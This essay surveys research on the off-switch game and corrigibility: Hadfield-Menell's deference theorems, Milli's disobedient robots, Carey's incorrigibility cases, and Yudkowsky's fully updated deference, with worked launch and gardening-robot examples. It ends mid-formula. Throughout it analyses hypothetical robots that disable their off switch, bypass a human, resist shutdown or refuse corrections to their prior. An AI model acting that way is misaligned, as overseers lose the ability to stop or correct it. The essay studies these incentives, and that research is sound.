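The solution describes what two players could achieve if they agreed on their strategies beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can program the human to follow her part. They ended with a reply to Wiener, who had advised making sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we want. Instead of putting in a specific purpose, they preferred to "design machines that provably converge to the right purpose as they go along".

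Fern's assistant had already helped a user without knowing her goal. In that model the user was part of the environment, so she had no reason to teach the assistant what she wanted. In the off-switch game the human must also be a player, because the result depends on why she presses the switch.

### The off-switch game

A robot has a plan, which is worth U to a human. She knows U but cannot simply write down her utility function for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U. The robot moves first and has three choices. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing her, for example by disabling its off switch. It can tell her what it intends and wait while she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Or it can switch itself off. Being off is worth 0, and both players receive the same payoff:

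| Robot's move | She presses the switch | She lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for her | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the plan go ahead when it is worth U to her. The robot's incentive to defer is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also write this as the smaller of two gains:

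Δ = min{ E[−U·(1 − π(U))], E[U·π(U)] }.

The left-hand gain is what the robot gets by waiting instead of acting, and it comes from the plans the human stops. The right-hand gain is what the robot gets by waiting instead of switching itself off, and it comes from the plans she allows.

Theorem 1 applies when the human is rational, meaning that she allows the plan exactly when U is at least 0. Δ is then never negative, and it is strictly positive if the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. She stops only plans with negative U, so the left-hand gain is the probability that the plan is bad multiplied by the average harm it would do if it is bad. She allows only plans that are not harmful, so the right-hand gain is the probability that the plan is good multiplied by its average benefit if it is good. Neither product can be negative, and both are positive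 if both kinds of plan are possible.

The launch from the 1960s theory can serve as the robot's plan, worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Letting the human decide gains 0.2 × 20 = 4 over launching at once and 0.8 × 10 = 8 over switching off. Δ is the smaller gain, 4, which is also what the perfect informant was worth to the firm. When the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with a given average, Δ grows with the spread. If the average is 4, Δ is about 0.33 for a standard deviation of 4 and about 3.05 for a standard deviation of 12.

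The theorem does not cover a robot that is certain of U. Under Corollary 1, waiting is optimal for such a robot only if the human is rational. This is why the robot that was certain about the taxi did worse by asking a traveller who sometimes cancelled by mistake. If the human never makes a mistake, the robot does equally well whether or not it waits. It then has no reason to disable the switch or to repair it, and the slightest inconvenience would be enough for it to do without the switch.

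The robot also gains nothing by waiting if the human chooses at random, like the traveller who tossed a coin, because her choice then gives it no evidence about its plan. If she lets the launch go ahead with probability p whatever it is worth to her, waiting is worth p × 4, which cannot exceed the 4 the robot gets by acting.

### When the human can be wrong

The person with access to the off switch is not always rational. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible for the car to show the toddler "a big red off ...".

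How reliable does she have to be? Suppose that she decides rightly with probability q, whether the launch is good or bad. Waiting gains 10 when the launch is good and she allows it, and loses 20 when it is bad and she allows it:

0.8 × q × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − q) × 20 = 12q − 4.

Launching at once is worth 4, so the robot should wait only if q, the probability that she is right, is above 2/3. If she is right 60% of the time, waiting is worth 3.2, so the robot loses 0.8 by letting her decide whether to switch it off.

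Now suppose that she only gives advice, with the same reliability, and the robot can ignore it. If she is right 60% of the time and tells it to stop, the probability of a good launch falls from 0.8 to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. Launching is then still worth about 1.8, so the robot launches whatever she advises and gets 4 overall, the same as it would without her advice. Once q exceeds 2/3, the robot stops when she objects, and following her advice gives the same result as handing her the switch.

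| Probability that she is right | She holds the switch | She only advises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' analogy with the value-of-information theorem therefore holds for the rational human they had in mind, because a robot that heard her verdict would always want to follow it. The analogy fails when q is below 2/3, because a robot that only heard her verdict would ignore it, whereas one that has handed over the decision cannot take it back.

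The more confident the robot is, the more reliable the human must be for waiting to be worthwhile. If the robot is 98% sure that the launch will go well, launching is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 10.2q − 0.4, where q is the probability that she is right. She therefore has to be right more than 96% of the time. This is a problem for safety because a robot that is confident for bad reasons will make the same calculation and disable its off switch when people most need it.

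The authors studied a human who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. She lets the plan go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how unreliable she is. At β = 0 she is rational, and as β grows her choice approaches a coin toss. With β = 10, she allows a launch worth +10 about 73% of the time and one worth −20 about 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, which is better than acting. She is wrong nearly a quarter of the time, but mostly about good launches, where a mistake costs 10 and not 20.

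If the robot's belief is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Theorem 2 splits the incentive into two parts:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

C is the event that she overrules the action the robot would have taken on its own best guess, and |μ| Pr(C) is the loss the robot would expect if she did so at random. This loss is subtracted from the benefit of waiting, which is the robot's uncertainty σ² multiplied by the average slope of π. The slope measures how strongly her willingness to allow a plan rises with its value. If it is zero or negative on average, the robot has no positive incentive to wait.

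"The Off-Switch Game" found that a robot was most useful to a customer when its uncertainty matched the evidence. In this version of the game, the robot receives a noisy signal of what the customer wants, and the designer can make it trust the signal less than it should. The extra doubt strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but after a point it also made the robot less useful. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, so the researchers expected human oversight to become harder to secure as machines take on more complex decisions.

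They also noted that, in the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. Critics later developed this limitation into a general objection.

### A robot that may disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who gives an order at every step and a robot that decides whether to follow it. The robot does not know how much weight she gives to various features of its actions. It learns this from her orders, though she may order the wrong thing. Like the listener in the last column of the table, the robot hears her view but makes the decision itself.

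The results are as expected from the theorem about information. A robot that picks the best action under its average estimate of her weights does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys. If she is rational, the two do equally well, because the first robot always follows her orders. If she is not, the first robot does better, but only because it sometimes disobeys. As it learns, it obeys less and less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. The worse she is at giving orders, the more she eventually gains from its disobedience, though the robot takes longer to learn from her.

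All this assumes that the robot has the right model of her preferences. In simulations with ten possible actions, her true preferences depended on ten features. When the robot's model also included irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than it should have been, but in the long run it still reached the best possible result. When the model was missing some of the ten features, the robot was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed.

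Suppose a traveller's robot considers only speed and comfort when choosing a taxi. One taxi is slow and shabby, another is average on both counts, and a third is fast and luxurious. No weights for speed and comfort make the average taxi better than both of the others. If the traveller orders the average taxi because she trusts its driver, the robot will not send it, whatever it infers from her order, since its model does not include trust in the driver.

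Milli and colleagues proposed a test for missing features. The robot estimates the person's weights as those that would make her orders most probable, setting aside any prior belief. Such a robot always obeys a first order that some set of weights could justify, as long as the weights stay within a generous limit. The test uses this fact. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether an estimate from that order alone would have led it to obey. If it often would not have, features are probably missing, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were. Its actions also do not change if it is wrong about how reliable the person is, whereas those of the theoretically optimal robot can.

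"Should Robots be Obedient?" (2017) concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now their designers should make them err on the side of obedience. The off-switch game shows that these goals conflict, because a robot that can ignore a harmful order can also ignore an order to stop.

### Two kinds of mistake

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that game theory assumes rational players, so a human who chooses badly is not a proper player. They replaced her with a rational player whose utility function is random. It is either the human's own or its exact opposite, in which case she makes the wrong choice. This gives the same behaviour as an error rate, and it let them drop the assumptions about bell curves and the formula for π(U).

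Whatever the robot believes, its best move depends on five numbers: the probability P₊ that the plan is good; the average value e₊ of a good plan and e₋ of a bad one; and the probabilities r₊ and r₋ that she decides rightly about a good plan and about a bad one. With P₋ = 1 − P₊, waiting is worth

P₊ r₊ e₊ + P₋ (1 − r₋) e₋.

For the launch, waiting is worth 8r₊ − 4(1 − r₋), or 12q − 4 when both probabilities are q. Waiting beats acting if the harm the supervisor prevents, 4r₋, exceeds the benefit lost when she stops a good launch, 8(1 − r₊). If she stops every bad launch and 40% of the good ones, waiting is worth 4.8, compared with 4 for acting, but its value falls to 3.2 if she stops 60% of the good ones. Needless shutdowns matter more than missed disasters in this example because the robot starts out fairly sure that the launch is good.

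### Errors in the robot's beliefs

The theorem also assumes that the probabilities the programmers put into the robot are accurate. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases in which a mistake in the reward function, such as a programming error, removes the incentive to follow a shutdown command. He compared these to the difficulties that Soares and colleagues had found with their shutdown button.

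In the launch example, one wrong number is enough to make the robot disable its switch. Suppose a programmer enters the bad outcome as +2 instead of −20. The robot now expects 8.4 from launching, and every value it considers possible is positive, so it sees no reason to stop. If she is right nine times in ten, waiting for her decision is worth only 7.56, so the robot disables the switch. If it had left the switch alone and she had tried to use it, the robot would have attributed her attempt to error, because no value it considers possible would justify stopping. The robot is still uncertain about the value of the launch, but it does not consider the correct bad outcome, −20, possible.

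Carey recommended systems that obey a shutdown command even if the prior distribution or reward function is wrong. Obedience could depend, for instance, on one small module that people have checked working correctly. He also found difficulties with simple ways of building such a guarantee into an agent that learns values.

*Human Control* lists conditions under which a CIRL agent will shut down whenever an attentive human would ask it to. The agent must be able to tell from its observations what she values, know everything she has observed, and be able to carry out the shutdown. She must not ask for a shutdown when it is unnecessary. An agent that meets the first condition has no doubt about her values, so it shuts down because it agrees with her.

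### What only one player knows

In the original game, the human knows exactly what the plan is worth. A footnote mentions that the robot might lack some fact she has, which gives it another reason to consult her. The robot may also know things that she doesn't.

Suppose an alarm goes off before the launch. As far as the human knows, it is equally likely to be genuine, which would make launching worth −20, or false, which would make it worth +10. The average is −5, so she would rationally stop the launch. Only the robot can read a log that shows whether the alarm is false. If the robot always waits for her, she always stops the launch, and the result is 0. If it launches whenever the log shows a false alarm and otherwise waits, the average result is 0.5 × 10 = 5. The robot therefore bypasses her half the time, although she makes no errors of reasoning and both want the same thing. It would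 not need to bypass her if it could show her the log.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) analysed games of this kind in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that even a machine assisting a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid shutdown when both play as well as they can. More surprisingly, limited communication between the two can make the machine defer less often, although communicating never lowers their joint payoff.

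In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends the robot a signal about her own preference, and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate her utilities before it acts, defers or does nothing. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If she is not, it leaves the switch alone only if its model represents uncertainty. The proof assumes that the two interact only once and that both know the prior probabilities, which the paper describes as unlikely in practice. Uncertainty is necessary in this result, but the launch example shows that it isn't sufficient, because with a human who is right 60% of the time, the robot is unsure whether the launch is good and still does better by going ahead without her.

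## The objection that the uncertainty runs out

The robot in the off-switch game can learn about its objective only by seeing whether the human presses the switch. A robot outside the game could also watch her or ask her questions. Once it has learned all it can, it learns nothing new from her decision about the switch, so it has no further reason to wait for her to decide. Yudkowsky set out this objection in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. The name refers to an agent that has already updated its beliefs on all the evidence.

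The index of Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, lists Yudkowsky as the article's author. He writes in it that "as of 2017" every formal proposal for a prior that would lead an AI to the right values had failed immediately, so he probably wrote or revised it that year, after the off-switch paper.

### Six options for a gardening robot

The AI in Yudkowsky's example starts by giving each of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, a one-third probability of being the right one. No outcome scores close to the best on all three. The AI also believes that people know which one is right, in the sense that they would score fairly well on it if left to themselves.

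Suppose that U₁ counts beds of vegetables, U₂ beds of flowers and U₃ beds of herbs. A robot can plant ten beds in a day, and its owner can plant six. Early evidence favours vegetables, so the robot starts on those, but its owner comes out and walks towards the off switch. The robot believes that she would not do this if she wanted vegetables. It drops U₁ and gives flowers and herbs a probability of 0.5 each. Yudkowsky first considers five options, then adds a sixth:

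| Option | Flowers are right | Herbs are right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Carry on with vegetables | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Switch to flowers | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 3. Switch to herbs | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 4. Maximise the average of U₂ and U₃, for instance with half of each | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5. Shut down and leave the garden to the owner | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6. Avoid being shut down, find out which is right, then plant it | 9 | 9 | 9 |

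Without the sixth option, the robot does best to shut down. The general condition for this is

½U₂(u) + ½U₃(u) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃).

Here u is the best outcome the AI can reach by maximising the average, and v₂ and v₃ are the outcomes people would bring about if U₂ or U₃ were right. In the garden example, the left side is 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 and the right side is 3 + 3 = 6. The robot shuts down because its owner, though slower, will plant the right thing.

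If she could plant only four beds, the robot would carry on with half of each. Yudkowsky gives a similar case in which the AI should make either paperclips or staples. Filling the universe with half of each would probably beat anything people could achieve. Shutting down becomes more attractive as the number of possibilities grows. If ten kinds of plant were equally likely to be right, the robot could expect only one bed of the right kind, so it would shut down for an owner who could plant two. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) argues that with a million possibilities, shutting down would be the best of the five options even if what people pursue matched the AI's true objective only very slightly.

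The sixth option removes this advantage. Finding out what its owner wants takes the robot as long as planting one bed, which leaves time for nine beds of the right kind, however many kinds were possible at the start. The robot doesn't need to be sure of finding out. If it identifies the right plant with probability r and otherwise plants nine useless beds, the option is worth 9r, which is more than the 6 from shutting down when r is above 2/3. If it is sure to find out, doing so is better than shutting down as long as it takes less time than planting four beds.

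The robot has this reason to stay on before it has learned anything. It doesn't know whether it will plant flowers or herbs, but it has to be running to plant either. The 2025 analysis of the off-switch problem as a signalling game cannot include this option, because its human and robot interact only once.

### When none of the candidates is right

If the owner does want flowers or herbs, the sixth option is also best for her, since she gets nine beds instead of six. But suppose she is reaching for the switch because she wants to keep her lawn, and each planted bed is worth −1 to her. Switching the robot off is worth 0 to her, and nine beds are worth −9. The robot still expects a value of 9, because every utility function it considers possible counts beds. It may ask her what she wants, but it can use the answer only to choose between plants.

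Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. When its makers try to shut it down, they argue that if it lets them, they will build a better future that probably contains a lot of their favourite colour, which the AI can only guess. The AI asks what their favourite colour is, is told it is red, and fills the universe with red paperclips.

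Yudkowsky uses T for the utility function that an AI will have once it has updated on everything it can observe. The AI only averages over any doubts that remain, so T works like a fixed objective. If T is far from what people want and the AI can foresee this, it has the same reasons to resist shutdown as an AI whose makers gave it T at the start. One example is Carey's robot, whose programmer had entered a harmful outcome as a beneficial one.

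The AI also has a reason to protect its prior, the probabilities it starts from, just as Dewey's value learner refused to let its owner correct its rule for interpreting evidence. If the owner offers to add "keep the lawn" to the robot's list of possibilities, the robot refuses, because every function now on the list gives an unplanted garden a value of 0.

### Keeping the AI from finding out

The sixth option depends on the AI being able to learn which function is right, so one could try to make it believe that it can't learn this from any observation. Yudkowsky shows that this belief undermines the reasons for shutting down. The robot leaves the garden to its owner because it believes she will plant flowers if flowers are right and herbs if herbs are right. But then it can learn which is right by watching what she plants.

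Suppose instead that she would do the same thing whichever was right, such as planting six beds of lavender, which is both a flower and a herb. The robot then learns nothing by watching her, but it can plant ten beds of lavender itself, so it still has no reason to shut down.

The designers could also make the robot uncertain about something unrelated to anything people do. But then its owner would know no more about the objective than the robot does, so the robot would maximise the average of the possible objectives.

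To shut down for the reason its makers have in mind, an AI would have to share their belief that its reasoning about values will come out wrong even after it has taken their objections into account. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to believe this, but whenever it sees people walking towards the switch, it can update on that observation and then trust its new conclusion. He compared the belief it would need to a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and that whichever he chooses will be the city where he dies. Some decision theories can represent this situation. Yudkowsky suggested studying them, but did not claim that any of them would produce an AI that lets people switch it off.

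### Historical-fact shutdown

According to a note in Arbital's article, researchers first noticed the problem while analysing "historical-fact shutdown" as a possible alternative to utility indifference. The note doesn't describe or date that proposal. Judging only by its name, it may have involved an AI whose goal depends on a fact about the past that the AI can discover but cannot change. If so, the AI would be uncertain about its objective, and people's attempts to shut it down could be evidence about that fact.

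The proposal presumably came after 2010, when Armstrong introduced utility indifference, and no later than the Arbital article. Arbital's survey of attempts to make utility indifference work, which includes an idea by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, does not mention the proposal. The note therefore suggests that people had looked at deference from uncertainty outside the Berkeley game, but not that they did so first.

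The 2015 paper on corrigibility is firmer evidence. In January of that year, Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues presented their case against relying on uncertainty about the utility function at a workshop. The Arbital article adds that an agent that is still uncertain will resist being switched off if it expects to learn more by staying on. Carey's paper came from Soares's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which announced it in September 2017 as a response to the off-switch paper.

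A commenter on Arbital's survey disagreed with the 2015 verdict, arguing that a principled treatment of uncertainty about values, including the value of information, would probably make an AI handle its off switch properly "if we are able to solve the rest of the AI control problem". The commenter also objected that indifference treats only the symptoms, since the original hope was for an AI with some intellectual humility. The quoted condition matters a great deal, because the rest of the control problem includes writing a good prior.

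### Does the objection need a bad prior?

Defenders of uncertain objectives reply that the AI in Yudkowsky's example gives no probability to the function that describes what people really want. If that function is among the candidates, they argue, an AI that judges shutting down to be worse for people may be correct, and people should be glad that it stays on. It may also be mistaken, but a more capable AI should make fewer such mistakes.

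This works for mistakes of fact, such as underestimating how many beds the owner can plant, but not for a wrong prior. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* calls learning people's true utility function the easy step, because even a permanently misaligned agent would want to know it for its own purposes. A more capable robot could work out why its owner is upset about the lawn and still plant over it.

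Stuart Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this objection in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten relayed in 2022. Russell thought it misunderstood the Berkeley proposal, because an AI could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had given every other objective a probability of zero, and then it would be another AI with a fixed objective. Yudkowsky answered that an AI can stop looking for evidence without being certain. He said it stops when it expects that more evidence would not be worth the trouble of getting, and that it can foresee that moment and protect itself until then.

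Russell also questioned the sixth option. In the off-switch game, a robot that is unsure whether its plan is harmless does best to announce the plan and wait. Staying on to observe is also a plan, so the same reasoning should apply. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that it is leaking fuel, in which case staying on would do 50 units of damage. The sixth option is now worth 9 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, less than the 6 from shutting down. Russell's point is correct for this robot, but only because its prior includes the possibility that staying on does harm, and it counts that harm as a loss. A robot without that possibility in its prior would stay on.

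The two sides disagree less about the logic than they appear to. Russell said that an AI with nothing left to learn could maximise the average of the objectives it still considers possible. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* also grants that uncertainty matters only while there is something left to learn, but does not find the objection very compelling.

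The main disagreement is whether anyone can write a prior and a learning rule that lead close enough to what people want. Russell argued that a small error would be tolerable, since people would probably still be much better off with 99.9% of the value of an AI with exactly the right objective than they would be on their own. Yudkowsky expected that under any rule people now know how to state, the AI's final average would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. He agreed that a correct rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But nobody would need to switch off an AI with a perfect rule, and an AI whose rule was missing one line would not let anyone add it.

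An AI can avoid leaving out the right function by giving some probability to every computer program that could serve as a utility function. But it also has to know what its observations imply about each program. For each one, it needs a probability that the owner would walk towards the switch if that program described what she wants. If those probabilities are wrong, the AI can settle on the wrong function even though the right one was among its candidates.

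Another reply is that an agent that has learned correctly needs no correction, and that it makes no sense to ask a rational agent to keep deferring to people after it has worked out that they are confused. This may be true of such an agent, but one that has learned the wrong values will also conclude that the people trying to stop it are confused. Its owner may be unable to tell which kind she has, so she wants a switch that works on both.

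Shutdown may also be worth more than the sixth option allows. Yudkowsky's comparison assumes that people manage without the AI after shutting it down, but they would probably correct it and start it again. If a corrected robot could still plant eight beds of the right kind, shutting down is worth 8, and staying on is better only if the robot is more than 8/9 sure that it can identify the right plant by itself. The prospect of correction helps only if the robot expects, by its current prior, that the correction will be an improvement, and it would not expect that of the lawn owner's correction.

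An intermediate view is that designers of uncertain AIs must still write a learning rule that eventually gives the right answer, but that the AI may take a long time to reach it. Until an AI has nearly exhausted the evidence, it can gain by consulting people, and researchers could use that time to improve their models of human preferences. An AI might also learn quite early that people want to be able to switch it off. Suppose the gardening robot counts overriding its owner as a loss of 5. The sixth option falls from 9 to 4, and the robot shuts down. It would shut down even if it were certain that she wanted flowers, because planting ten beds against her will would be worth only 5. The robot then accepts the switch because it has learned that she wants to be able to use it, not because it is still unsure what to plant.

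## What the formal models inherited and what they rediscovered

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised a version of this objection in the conclusion to *The Off-Switch Game*. They warned that a robot with another source of information about its objective might disable its switch, learn what it could from that source, and only then decide whether to go ahead. The gardening robot does the same when it avoids shutdown to find out what to plant. Arbital's article instead traces the problem to historical-fact shutdown. Neither text mentions the other, and their dates are too close to show who noticed the problem first.

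The argument for uncertain objectives raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Two groups can reach the same argument separately, so to tell whether one took it from the other, we have to look at what people cited, what they later remembered and where they met.

### What the Berkeley papers cite

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, has 26 references. It opens with Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine. It cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* once, for the long-term importance of giving machines the right objectives, but not for the book's sealed envelope or its formula for an agent that learns its values. It does not cite *Creating Friendly AI*, Dewey, Soares or Horvitz.

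Most of the references in "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" are to work on learning from people's behaviour, and the paper draws directly on some of that work. It extends a result of Ramachandran and Amir to show that a robot with nothing more to learn should act on its average estimate of the reward. Suppose a woman who can make paperclips or staples makes two staples whenever θ, the value she puts on a paperclip, is below one third. A robot that starts out treating every θ between zero and one as equally likely, and then sees her make two staples, should act as though θ were one sixth. The paper also describes Fern's assistant as a special case of its game, in which θ stands for one particular goal.

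Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge a source in economics, the principal–agent problem of how an employer can set wages so that an employee serves the employer's interests. They cite Steven Kerr's article "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". Unlike an employee, a robot has no desires beyond the objective its designers give it, so they concluded that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the designers' inability to state the right reward. In the off-switch paper they compared this problem to incomplete contracts, which leave some circumstances uncovered.

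*The Off-Switch Game* has 13 references. It cites Turing for the idea of turning off the power, Omohundro for the incentive to prevent it, and Soares and colleagues for the shutdown problem. It also cites a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, who showed that certain learning algorithms can find the best policy even if people interrupt them. It does not cite *Creating Friendly AI*, Dewey or Bostrom, and Yudkowsky appears only as a co-author of the paper by Soares and colleagues. It names the theorem on the value of information but gives no source for it.

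### From the shutdown problem to the game

In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that the off-switch paper had two origins. His group wanted to translate some ideas from the corrigibility paper by Soares and colleagues into their own framework. Russell had also been discussing existential risk from AI with other AI researchers, and the possibility of turning a system off kept coming up.

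The slides for a talk at a 2016 colloquium hosted by MIRI show how the translation worked. Hadfield-Menell, in *The Off Switch*, quoted the definition of corrigibility from Soares and colleagues. He then modelled a human who presses the switch with a fixed probability P, whatever the robot's plan is worth to her. If the robot gets R for finishing its job and S for being shut down, leaving the switch alone is worth

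P·S + (1 − P)·R.

If S is lower than R, the robot disables the switch, and if S is higher, it switches itself off. Soares and colleagues had found both failures with a fixed shutdown reward. An average of two numbers cannot exceed the larger one, so no choice of rewards gives the robot a positive reason to leave the decision to her.

Hadfield-Menell considered penalising the robot for switching itself off, but the designer would then have to list every bad action in advance. He also considered making the robot indifferent to shutdown, but it would then have no reason to preserve the switch. He concluded that the robot has to value a shutdown differently when the human carries it out. The off-switch game does this by making the human's decision depend on how much she values the robot's plan, so the robot can do better by waiting for her decision than by acting or switching itself off.

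The group thus took the problem from Soares and colleagues, as it acknowledged, but the solution seems to have come from its own work. Its paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which modeled a robot that is uncertain about the reward, appeared in June 2016, five months before the off-switch paper.

Soares and colleagues had discussed uncertainty about the utility function as a route to corrigibility, and rejected it, in a paper the Berkeley researchers knew. The Berkeley researchers may have taken the rejected suggestion and made it work. But Russell had been writing about inferring rewards from behaviour since 1998, so the simpler explanation is that they applied a model they already had.

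### Contacts, and what a missing citation proves

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) traces his concern with the consequences of success in AI to the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. Its first edition, in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?". He recalls that by 2010 many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might not be a good thing, but he calls them "mostly outsiders" and names none of them in that passage. By 2013 he was convinced the issue belonged in mainstream research.

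The documented contacts between the groups came later. In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong worked, presented Russell's comment on Edge.org as a description of its own position. In 2016 MIRI hosted a talk by Hadfield-Menell. In August 2017 Wängberg and colleagues published a generalisation of the off-switch game that they wrote "grew out of a MIRIx workshop", one of the local workshops MIRI supported. MIRI announced Carey's critique at about the same time.

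These contacts show that the groups knew each other's current work by 2016, but not that anyone at Berkeley had read *Creating Friendly AI*, published fifteen years earlier.

The missing citation also doesn't prove that none of the authors had read the earlier work. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that some of the motivation for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning was "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015", and recalled that existential risk had been something of a taboo among AI researchers. Authors in that position may leave out a source that would put reviewers off. People also pick up ideas in conversation without knowing where they began.

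### Resemblance through common sources

Some ideas in the formal models look inherited from earlier writers because both drew on the same sources. Yudkowsky in 2001 and the Berkeley group in 2016 each reasoned that an agent gains by leaving a source of information open, which applies a theorem that Savage and Good had proved. In his January 2017 slides, *Stuart Russell Workshop*, Russell quoted Turing on turning off the power and then compared his group's theorem with the "non-negative value of information". Dewey and the Berkeley group both cite Omohundro on the problem of machines that protect their goals.

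Boutilier's interview program and the Berkeley game both treat a person's utility as the hidden state of a POMDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Boutilier, but for a 1999 paper on how agents coordinate. They reduced their game to a POMDP using a 2013 method by Nayyar and colleagues for teams whose members have private information. In this method, an imaginary coordinator, who sees only what all the members see, gives each member a rule for using their private information.

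Horvitz's LookOut chose between acting, asking and doing nothing by almost the same calculation as the robot in the off-switch game. The similarity is weak evidence that LookOut influenced the game, since anyone who compares the expected utility of asking a person with that of acting or doing nothing will arrive at something similar.

Later researchers have made some of these connections explicit. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) cites both Arbital's article and the statistician David Blackwell's work from the 1950s on comparing experiments. The link to decision theory also means that its conditions apply. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argued that an agent might fail to defer, either because it does not value learning or because, even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

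### How far each proposal went

The table compares the main proposals with the four steps of the argument. Its last column covers only proofs that deferring is beneficial, not other theorems.

| Proposal | 1. External objective | 2. Belief over objectives | 3. People's behaviour as evidence | 4. Reason to stay open to correction | Proof of step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | A warning to designers | No | No | No | No |
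| Horvitz, 1999 | Yes | Yes, over the user's goals | Yes | A reason to ask; switch not considered | No |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Yes | Yes, over descriptions of the goal | Yes, mainly what programmers say | Yes for changes to goals; shutdown not considered | No |
| Boutilier, 2002 | Yes | Yes | Yes, answers to questions | A reason to ask; switch not considered | No |
| Yudkowsky, 2004 | Yes | Yes | One source among several | People can stop it only before launch | No |
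| Fern and colleagues, 2007 | Yes | Yes, over listed goals | Yes | Not considered | No |
| Dewey, 2011 | Depends on the designer's rule | Yes | Depends on the designer's rule | Not considered | No |
| Christiano, 2012 | Yes | Yes, over the value of U | Not required | Not considered | No |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Yes | Yes | One source among several | A reason to learn | No |
| Soares and colleagues, 2015 | No | Discussed and rejected | No | Indifference instead | No |
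| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, June 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes, including teaching | Not considered | No |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, November 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes, including the switch | Yes | Yes |

*Creating Friendly AI* is the only earlier proposal in the table with a version of all four steps. Its idea is similar to that of the Berkeley papers, but the evidence above documents no link between them. The same is true of Dewey's value learner, Christiano's definition and Horvitz's thresholds. The Berkeley papers do have a documented link to Bostrom, but it concerns the importance of the problem. The Berkeley researchers thus inherited the off-switch problem from writers on AI risk and most of their tools from their own field. As far as the documents show, they then rediscovered the argument that connects the problem to those tools.

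### Hibbard's claim

In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Bill Hibbard (2019) wrote that the ideas in his 2012 conference paper were "very similar" to those in Russell's book. The paper had won a prize from the Singularity Institute but, by his account, people had since largely forgotten it. He called Russell's agreement "a form of vindication".

Hibbard went through the three principles in Russell's book: the machine should serve human preferences, start out uncertain about them, and learn them from behaviour. Hibbard's agent learns models of people from its interactions with the world and revises them periodically. It uses each person's model to assign utility values to possible futures, and maximises the sum of those values across people.

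The likeness holds for the first and third principles but is weaker for uncertainty. In Hibbard's two-stage design, the acting agent takes over only once it has a model of each person's preferences. The argument for deference requires the machine to be still uncertain while it acts, and able to weigh what it would learn from a person's objection.

Hibbard did not accuse Russell of borrowing, and his article records no reply from Russell. Russell had not cited Hibbard's work, but Hibbard admitted that his own paper had also failed to cite the research on inverse reinforcement learning.

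### What was new in 2016 and 2017

The main novelty was to make the human a player who receives the same payoff as the robot. Earlier, Yudkowsky had treated the programmers much like measuring instruments, and Fern had treated the user as part of the environment.

Because "The Off-Switch Game" models the human's choices, it can express the incentive to defer as a number, Δ. Yudkowsky had compared particular cases, such as 90% with 50%. Δ can be calculated for any belief about the plan's value and any pattern of human decisions.

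"The Off-Switch Game" also proves that if the human is rational, waiting is optimal for the robot. When the robot is certain what the plan is worth, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational.

Their conditions on human error went further than anything in the earlier texts. To derive them when the robot's belief is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they used a standard identity:

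E[U·π(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)],

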